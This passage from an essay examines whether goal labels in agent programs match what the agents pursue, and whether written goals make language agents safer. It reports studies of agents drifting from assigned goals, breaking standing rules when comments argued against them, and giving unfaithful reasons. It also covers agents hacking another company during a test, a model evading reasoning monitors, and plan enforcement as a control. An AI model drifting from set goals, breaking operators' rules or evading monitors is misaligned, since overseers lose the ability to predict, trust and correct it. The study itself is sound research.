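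The test shows only that the label did not help to produce the behaviour, so the label may still be accurate. Renaming the goal would not change what a supermarket robot does, whether it is one that returns honey to aisle 9 or the one that leaves it among the batteries. If the label matches the behaviour, that is because the programmer made sure it did.

### When the program reads the name

Language models respond to words, so renaming can change what they do. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new planning tasks from eight domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. The models were tested first with the original names, then with the names of all actions, objects and relations replaced by random strings. Each task came with a formal description of the starting situation, the goal and what every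 action requires and changes, so a solver could in principle do without the names. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked their plans.

| Solver | Tasks solved with ordinary names | Tasks solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

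Renaming did not affect the classical planner, and it would not affect the greenhouse robot either. Every language model that had solved any tasks solved fewer after the renaming, though Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about 6% fewer. It also wrote substantially more reasoning for the renamed tasks, so the original names had reduced the reasoning it needed.

Gemini doesn't seem to have coped as well as it did because it recognised familiar puzzles under their new names. In its written reasoning, it often recognised the puzzles in four of the domains, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and never did in the other four. Yet after the renaming it solved seven fewer tasks in each group of four.

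These counts measure how much the models' planning depends on names. They don't show whether renaming changed any model's goal, because a model that fails a renamed task may just have produced an invalid plan for the right goal.

The effect also depends on how the model interprets what it reads. In one test in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded on 60% of the tasks with obscured names. It succeeded on 98% after the researchers asked it to translate the names back into meaningful ones, although the structure of the planning problem was the same.

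A symbolic planner needs this kind of interpretation only when its goals and action descriptions use different words. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that a planner called NL-PDDL solved 70% of block-stacking tasks with ordinary names, and 70% with each of two sets of replacement names, without calling a language model. It had to call one for a further version, in which the goals and action descriptions used different vocabularies. The greenhouse robot had the same difficulty with `soaked`, since its plans only mentioned `moist`.

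### How to rename for a language model

Renaming is harder to do properly when the agent includes a language model. In the prompt for *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), `on` becomes `pred7` and `stack` becomes `act3`, but the file still has the domain name `mystery-blocks` and a comment that mentions blocks. A classical planner would ignore both, but a language model can use them as clues, so a tester also has to rename or remove comments, file names and tool descriptions.

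Misleading names may reveal more than meaningless ones about whether an agent goes by an action's name or its formal description. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists twenty vocabularies for the same blocks task. Some use nonsense such as "tltezi", and others use unrelated words such as "swim" and "fire". One uses "release", "grasp", "separate" and "combine", which look like the opposites of picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking, respectively. If the formal description made "release" the action for picking up a block, an agent that chose it to put a block down would be following the name instead of the description.

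For many language-model agents, though, only an English sentence defines the goal. If someone replaces "put the returned goods in their places" with "G0034", the agent has nothing left to pursue. Unlike a label in AgentSpeak, the sentence is the model's main evidence about what to do, so the result depends on whether the model takes "their places" to mean the aisle, the exact shelf or anywhere tidy.

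Programmers can narrow this down with written explanations like those for the grid agent, but these also need interpretation. One wording that Ciatto and colleagues suggest for the goal `reach(Obj)` is that the agent wants to be where it perceives the object in its surroundings, but their example plans continue until the agent and the object are in the same cell. A model that followed this wording literally could stop one cell short of home and arguably have met the goal as stated.

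### Cases where the label is hard to judge

Suppose an online shop's agent has the goal `advise(customer)`, and every plan for it ends by recommending the shop's own brand of heater. That heater may be the best choice for a small room, so a tester who tried only small rooms would find that the agent's behaviour matched the goal's name. The plans actually promote the shop's brand, but this shows only when a customer with a large room asks and the agent recommends the same heater.

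An aim can also have no label. In OASIS, saving fuel shaped each aircraft agent's plans but did not appear among its goals. If new engines made a different descent use less fuel, the agent would keep using the old descents and burn more fuel than necessary until somebody changed the plan library. Saving fuel was the programmers' aim, while the agent had something closer to a fixed preference for certain descents, which saved fuel as long as the programmers' assumptions were true.

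If an agent can pass a goal's test without achieving the intended result, how much this matters depends on how the agent finds its actions. For the supermarket robot, the weight on the trolley only determines when it stops. A second robot could have the same goal label and test but use a planner that searches for any sequence of actions that makes the weight zero. If it can tip the trolley, it may well leave the honey on the floor, since this takes fewer steps. The second robot's goal is in effect to pass the test, but someone comparing the two robots' goal entries would see no difference.

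Finally, the goal store may contain a goal that no plan uses. Suppose the supermarket robot still has the entry `quiet(aisles)` from an earlier version, but somebody has deleted the plans that made it slow down near customers. If unused entries cause no errors, the robot behaves the same with or without this one, so the name doesn't describe anything the robot pursues. An entry for a fire alarm can also have no visible effect for years, so a tester has to create the situation a goal is meant for before concluding that it does nothing. If a language model receives the whole goal store in its prompt, even a leftover entry might influence it, because `quiet(aisles)` is in the prompt whether or not any plan mentions it.

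### The case for calling it a goal

Several people who thought carefully about the question believed that part of a program can properly be called a goal, though McDermott's criticism can leave the impression that this is always a mistake. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argued that saying a machine has beliefs or wants is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine.

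McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat. It can have three beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. McCarthy concedes that describing it this way adds little to what an engineer already knows. Such descriptions were more useful when the upstairs of his house became too hot. He asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. Asking what the devices believed and tried to do helped to organise the search for the fault without studying the wiring.

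McCarthy also judges such descriptions by how much of the machine's behaviour they explain as doing what it believes will achieve its goals. If two explain as much, he prefers the one with fewer beliefs. When a programmer has explicitly stored sentences as a program's beliefs, McCarthy hopes they will do well by these criteria, and he says it would be somewhat embarrassing if an entirely different set did as well or better. The supermarket robot has this problem with its goal, because "each item in the nearest gap" explains more of its behaviour than `in_place(returns)`.

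In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1981) proposed that computers can be described at a level above their programs, which contains only an agent's knowledge, goals and possible actions. He calls the rule governing this level the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. An observer can therefore predict what an agent will do without knowing how it works inside. Newell thinks observers can infer goals from behaviour because goals are fairly stable.

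By this rule, a goal alone doesn't settle which of two successful methods the agent will choose. Newell allows for more general goals, such as keeping costs low, that decide between such methods. On his account, OASIS could have had the goal of saving fuel even though it had no entry for it, at least while its descents used the least fuel.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had made a similar proposal in *Intentional Systems* (1971), about systems whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to them. The observer assumes that the system is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts the view that having a belief is like having a virus, an objective internal fact that an observer may guess, with the view that it is more like having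 style or talent, where the answer depends partly on the observer's interests. But he doesn't regard the descriptions as arbitrary. In a passage reprinted in *The intentional stance*, he writes that beliefs, desires and intentions pick out patterns in human affairs that persist through all sorts of physical disturbance.

Newell thought he and Dennett were describing the same class of systems, but he disagreed that the description is only the observer's interpretation. He held that the knowledge level is as real as the circuit level. This dispute matters less to someone inspecting an agent than the test the three accounts share. If treating "laundry dry by six" as the laundry robot's goal correctly predicts that it will use the line in sunshine, the dryer in rain and neither once the clothes are dry, the label is accurate, even though the interpreter would work equally well if the goal were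 named G0034.

That seems right. McDermott himself condemned the researcher only "until proven innocent", and successful predictions are the kind of proof he was asking for.

Jonathan Bennett, another philosopher, wanted a stricter condition. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he considers an animal that seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs. The goal of getting food unites behaviour that no single physical mechanism explains. A single mechanism already explains what a thermostat does, so saying that it wants 65 degrees adds nothing. The laundry robot meets Bennett's condition somewhat better than the thermostat, since drying on the line and drying in the machine have little in common except the result. The supermarket robot meets it less well, because its one rule about the nearest gap explains everything it does, and calling that rule a goal adds hardly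 anything.

### What would show that a label is accurate

Editing a goal is the most direct way to check whether its name describes what the agent pursues. Changing only the label on the supermarket robot's goal doesn't change what the robot does. Changing the test so that a kilogram may remain on the trolley makes the robot stop earlier, but it still puts the honey among the batteries. If the plan is changed so that the robot looks up each item's own shelf, the honey goes to aisle 9. The edits show that the plan, not the label, determines where things go.

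McCarthy explains that such an experiment assumes one can change the machine's intention and leave everything else as it was. He would call an output a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different, and deciding that requires such a change. His example is a quantity that depends on *x*, *y* and *z*. It equals 3 when all three are 1, and 5 when *x* is 2 and the others stay at 1. But somebody may object that if *x* were 2, *y* would be 3, and the result might not be 5.

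A tester can usually edit the goal in a BDI program without changing the stored beliefs, but giving a language-model agent a new goal may also change what the model assumes about its situation. An agent told to "clear the shelves" might infer that the shop is closing and start discarding goods it would otherwise have kept. The tester then can't attribute the difference in behaviour to the goal alone. Stating the relevant facts in the prompt, including that the shop is staying open, would help.

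Varying the situation matters just as much, because several descriptions will fit an agent that people have seen in only a few situations. McCarthy compares the problem to breaking a code, where two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. Watching the agent for a week with the honey jars next to their own shelf is like having only a short message. It is more useful to observe the agent where rival descriptions predict different actions, such as when the shelf in aisle 9 is full, a trolley is in the wrong aisle or a sensor is blocked.

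The tester should also write down the predictions before running the agent. Suppose the supermarket robot handles 50 items, and for 30 of them the nearest gap is in the right place. Someone who relies on the label will predict 30 destinations correctly, or 60%, which may sound like partial success. Someone who predicts "nearest gap" will get all 50 right, including the 20 on which the two predictions differ.

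A prediction based on a goal's label can fail even when the label is accurate. Newell calls his own level of description radically incomplete, and illustrates this with a story about a princess who knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides a rival. Her lover will open the door she indicates. She wants him to live but doesn't want to lose him to the rival, so even someone who knew all her beliefs and goals couldn't tell which door she chose. An agent with two conflicting goals and no stored priority between them may be equally unpredictable, even if both goals are labeled accurately.

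Evidence that a classical agent's goal name matches what it pursues stays valid as long as the program and its surroundings don't change. A language-model agent needs repeated runs, because its answers vary, and tests of different lengths, because some agents drift from a stated goal during long tasks. The developer also has to repeat the tests after switching to another model, because two models can depend on the same words to very different degrees, as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did on the renamed tasks.

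## The argument that written goals make language agents safer

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the most ambitious claim for readable goals in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They argue that people would be much less likely to lose control of a highly capable AI if its goals were sentences in ordinary language. They define a language agent as a program that calls a language model repeatedly and keeps beliefs, desires and plans as sentences in files. The Utah agent fits this description. The design is very close to that of BDI systems, but the paper's reference list includes no work on them.

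### From sentences in a file to a lower risk

The argument has four premises:

1. A language agent stores its beliefs, desires and plans in ordinary language.
2. These sentences drive its actions, because the program around the model determines how the model uses each of them.
3. People can therefore read what the agent is trying to do, and correct or stop it.
4. An agent trained end to end by reinforcement learning has no such sentences and may learn a goal that its developers didn't intend.

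Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate the first two premises with Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a written backstory and records its observations as sentences. A language model rates how important these memories are, writes a plan for the day from the relevant ones, and revises the plan when something happens. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people for their votes.

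For the fourth premise, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its developers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to turn the brick upside down. Another agent learned to open chests in a place with few keys, and then collected keys it didn't need in a place with many. A developer could instead tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, or tell it that keys are only for opening chests. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect the agent's language model to have enough common sense to plan accordingly.

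That answers both examples well, but the model inside a language agent is also trained. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own list of training failures includes language models that adjust their answers to what they expect the user to think, and one that explained how to steal without getting caught. The model that interprets the goal "put the red bricks on the blue ones" may have such faults even though the sentence itself does not.

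They apply their argument to Joe Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming that somebody builds it. Each probability below assumes that the statements above it are true.

| Statement | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
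| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the overall reduction in risk as about one order of magnitude, though their two examples reduce it by factors of about 200 and 5. They expect people to detect and disable an agent that plans to seek power, so the third row depends most directly on readable plans. If that row stayed at 0.4, the totals would be 0.5% and 3.7%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the stored plans really drive the agent.

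### Replies to objections

One objection is that a future model might develop its own goals and, when asked to plan a Valentine's Day party, could write a plan that secretly served them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead and no way to determine which answers would serve its goals. The model's weights also stay the same while the agent runs, so to carry out a long scheme, the model would have to leave notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

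The point about notes is good if somebody reads them and understands what they are for. The claim that the model doesn't know it is controlling an agent is outdated. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four models as stock traders. All four had built-in support for using tools and were told in their instructions that they were managing a portfolio.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest having an older, trusted model rate how dangerous each plan is, or letting the agent act only when ten copies of its model recommend the same plan. The copies would share whatever dispositions the model has, so the older model seems the better check. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research where they posted the paper, noted that Paul Christiano had worried about attacks on the underlying model in a similar design. Christiano's solutions had significant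 drawbacks, and the commenter saw no comparable discussion for language agents.

Another objection is that a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that two early models sometimes changed their answers to match a hint in the prompt and then justified them without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a language agent's prompts wouldn't contain such hints, and that GPT-4 didn't make these mistakes when they tried similar prompts. But an agent that reads email or other people's code will encounter many hints that its developer didn't write.

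They concede more about unfamiliar situations. Suppose a language agent is mining the seabed, out of contact with people, and finds intelligent life that the mining harms. They see a real danger that the agent would keep mining. They answer that a person might do the same, and that the agent would probably still write down reasons that people could understand.

The philosopher Yum objects that AI that is easier to align is also easier for malicious people to use. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns but replies that the paper's central claim is only about people losing control of AI.

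### Stock traders under pressure

Arike and colleagues tested whether agents keep to a written goal by having each one manage investments for a fictional firm. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a model's input, gave the agent the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step represented three months, and at each one the agent received market news and could buy or sell stocks. It also received emails and articles encouraging it to pursue the other goal, but none that ordered it to switch.

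The drift score compares this with a run without pressure. If an agent put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its score was 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

Arike and colleagues ran each test 20 times on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted over 30 steps. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal removed nearly all the drift.

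In a harder test, the agent had to make money first and return to cutting emissions once the fund was large enough. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, some with 64 such steps and more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before the switch. All the models were more likely to keep unsuitable stocks than to buy new unsuitable ones.

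The length of the transcript explained little of the drift, since a filler message of the same length caused much less. Replacing the agent's earlier replies with random text caused more drift, which suggests that the models were imitating their own past behaviour. Arike and colleagues consider this evidence only suggestive.

The goal in the system prompt never changed, so an operator who relied on it would have predicted many of the purchases wrongly. Asking the agent for its goal worked better, because at the end of the hardest runs the models that had drifted most were also the most likely to state the wrong goal. This is encouraging, although an agent asked at that point could be inferring its goal from the trades it has just made.

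### Changing the goal halfway

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the stock-trading test with newer models and a more explicit prompt. The new models showed practically no drift over 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then had them take over for 10 steps after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before answering usually recognised the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. In a similar test with a hospital queue, most of the models recovered, so the result depends a lot on the task.

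Another experiment tested whether a person can change an agent's behavior as expected by editing its goal. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did too. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch.

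A similar edit worked on the greenhouse robot because its interpreter had no other source of goals. A language model also reads the transcript of its earlier actions, which may imply a different goal. An operator could clear the transcript after editing the goal, but the agent would lose any useful facts recorded there.

### Rules that conflict with training

Training can also favour one side of a conflict. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming requests and a standing rule, such as leaving personal data unanonymised to make it more useful. In some runs, comments in the code argued against the rule. Other runs reversed both the rule and the arguments. The researchers tested three models, with ten runs in each condition.

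GPT-5 mini followed the rule against anonymising data until the comments argued for privacy, and then broke it almost every time. When the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security, it broke the rule in every run by the ninth request. It rarely broke the opposite rules, which favoured privacy and security. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned toward privacy and security in two of the three comparisons, whereas Grok Code Fast 1 gave up privacy to make the data more useful.

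Some of the comments claimed to be mandatory notices from auditors or lawyers, so an agent could reasonably have concluded that its rule was out of date. An open-minded BDI agent may also drop a goal when the reason for it disappears, but its designer specifies that condition in advance. The models' training probably influenced which arguments persuaded them, and nobody could have learned which ones by reading the rule. The codebases were small and the choices somewhat artificial, so these rates may not apply to ordinary programming.

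### Rules the model no longer sees

When an agent's transcript becomes too long, the scaffold often replaces the older part with a summary. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested how this affects rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company. Agents based on seven models received a rule, worked on other tasks, and then received a request that would break it.

| What the model could see | Requests in which it did the forbidden thing |
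|---|---|
| No rule | 47% |
| The rule, in the full transcript | 0% |
| A summary of the transcript | 30% |

The difference between the first two rows is good evidence for the second premise, since the written rule clearly affected what the models did. In another test, with GLM-5.1, a summary without the rule led to violations 60% of the time, and restoring the rule reduced this to zero. An operator could find the rule in the original policy file and not realise that the model was working without it.

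This problem is fairly easy to fix. In Chen's tests, rules in the system prompt survived because the scaffold didn't summarise that prompt. Code that put the rule back after every summary, as a reminder of about 47 tokens, prevented all violations.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes losing a goal from losing track of what it refers to. A language-model gardener might still have the goal of watering tray 1 and descriptions of both trays, but confuse the two. AgentSpeak's interpreter prevents this by carrying the value `tray1` from step to step. In a language model, the connection between the goal and the tray may exist only inside the network while it processes the text, so reinserting the goal might not restore it.

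### Plans as advice

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program in which a language model fixes software bugs. Its standard instructions are to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and check the patch, but the program doesn't make the model follow this plan.

Liu and colleagues score compliance as the cube root of the product of three fractions. The first is the share of planned phases the agent carried out, the second is the share it carried out in the right order, and the third falls if it added phases that weren't in the plan. An agent that found and patched the code without writing any tests would score (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

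The four models followed the plan to different degrees. GPT-5 mini, for example, usually skipped reproducing the bug. Without a plan, the agents fell back on workflows they had learned in training and fixed fewer bugs. Repeating the plan every five steps improved both compliance and results. Agents given a poor plan did worse than agents given none. The written plan therefore influenced what the agents did, but so did habits from training.

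Liu and colleagues list optimisation for short-term reward as one reason agents depart from the plan. This weakens the contrast in the fourth premise, because a language agent can also have habits that developers rewarded during training.

Departing from a plan can be sensible. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) tested agents that built browser games over about a thousand model calls. Their work served the current goal 96% to 100% of the time. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its first plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, though all of its work still served the goal. Most of the departures were work on features approved after the agent wrote the plan.

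### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A person who reads an agent's plan may also want to know why the agent chose it. To test the reasons that language models give, researchers have run experiments much like Debrief's on simulated pilots. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after someone changes an essential step, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

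Another warning sign is when a model gives the same answer to two questions, though it can't be right for both, and justifies it differently each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful. That supports Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's expectation that newer models would do better, but not their view that the problem needs little attention.

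Reasons can be accurate but incomplete, as the pancake robot's were. *Lie to Me* reports earlier work in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out key factors.

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) tested agents in a poker simulator that had a correct move for every decision. Wang checked separately whether an agent's decision followed from its reasoning and whether the agent then carried out that decision. Most of the failures were of the first kind. About a third of the errors that Wang could interpret in Claude Haiku's play came from misapplying a rule the agent had just stated, compared with 8% for DeepSeek. If this pattern holds outside poker, an operator can learn more about an agent's next move from its stated decision than from its reasoning.

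*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a report on OpenAI agents that hacked another company during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the report in August 2026. The investigators had to infer the agents' apparent motive from their messages and reasoning.

Such investigations may become harder. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could evade monitors that read its reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed it to. But OpenAI also said the model was less likely overall than an earlier model to break safety restrictions. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding of a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's reasoning.

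### A fixed interpreter and a trained model

PRS and AgentSpeak satisfy the second premise because their interpreters can perform an action only if an adopted plan contains it. These agents could still have preferences that were missing from their goals, as OASIS did. But those preferences were in the plans, the plans' contexts or the code that chose between plans, and an engineer with access to all of these could find them.

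A language model adds a source of behaviour that nobody can read in this way. AgentSpeak's interpreter ignores what names mean, as the renaming test showed. A language model has learned about watering in training, so it can act on a goal without a ready-made plan. The same training can lead the model to break a rule about personal data because it gives more weight to privacy than to the rule. Developers can't easily keep the common sense that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on while removing every other disposition.

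The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports a formal argument that this could affect whole groups of agents. If the instructions for each role provide only weak evidence about what to do, agents with different roles may fall back on the same habits from training and act almost identically, even though an operator would read a different job description for each.

In AgentSpeak, an action can be traced to its goal because the intention stack shows which plan produced it. When a language model writes that it is emailing a client to advance a certain goal, that explanation of its behaviour may be wrong, so somebody has to test it.

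### Allowing only planned actions

One reply is that the scaffold can restore the missing connection. The model writes a plan, and ordinary code checks it and blocks any action that isn't in the plan. Suppose an agent is organising Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's Valentine's Day party. Its plan is to find a free date, book the village hall and email the 30 people on the guest list. The code lets it use the calendar, pay that hall and write to those addresses, so the model can't use these tools to pay anyone else, whatever its dispositions.

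But the plan leaves the wording of the emails open, and the model could use them to ask the guests for money. The stock traders are a better example, because a plan to "invest this quarter's budget" would have allowed every purchase that Arike and colleagues counted as drift. To prevent those purchases, the code would need a list of permitted stocks, so somebody would again have to turn the goal into exact conditions. The more exactly the plan controls the agent, the more knowledge people have to write down, as they did for the classical plan libraries.

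Enforcement also makes the agent less flexible. If the village hall floods, the party agent can't book the café next door until it has a new plan. If the model can change the plan at any time, the plan is a useful record but barely restricts the agent. If a person has to approve each change, the agent may wait for hours. In *3D GameDev Arena*, a strict rule would have blocked work that nearly always served the goal. Enforcing a poor plan would probably also do more harm, because the agent couldn't ignore it as Liu and colleagues' agents could.

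*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a looser arrangement in which the model chooses a type of planning, such as following fixed steps or searching among alternatives, and ordinary code passes the task to a program designed for that type. This makes the agent's general method predictable but leaves much of the detail to the model.

A developer could also enforce the plan only for actions that are hard to undo. The party agent could then look for another venue as soon as it learned about the flood, but it would need an approved plan before paying the deposit.
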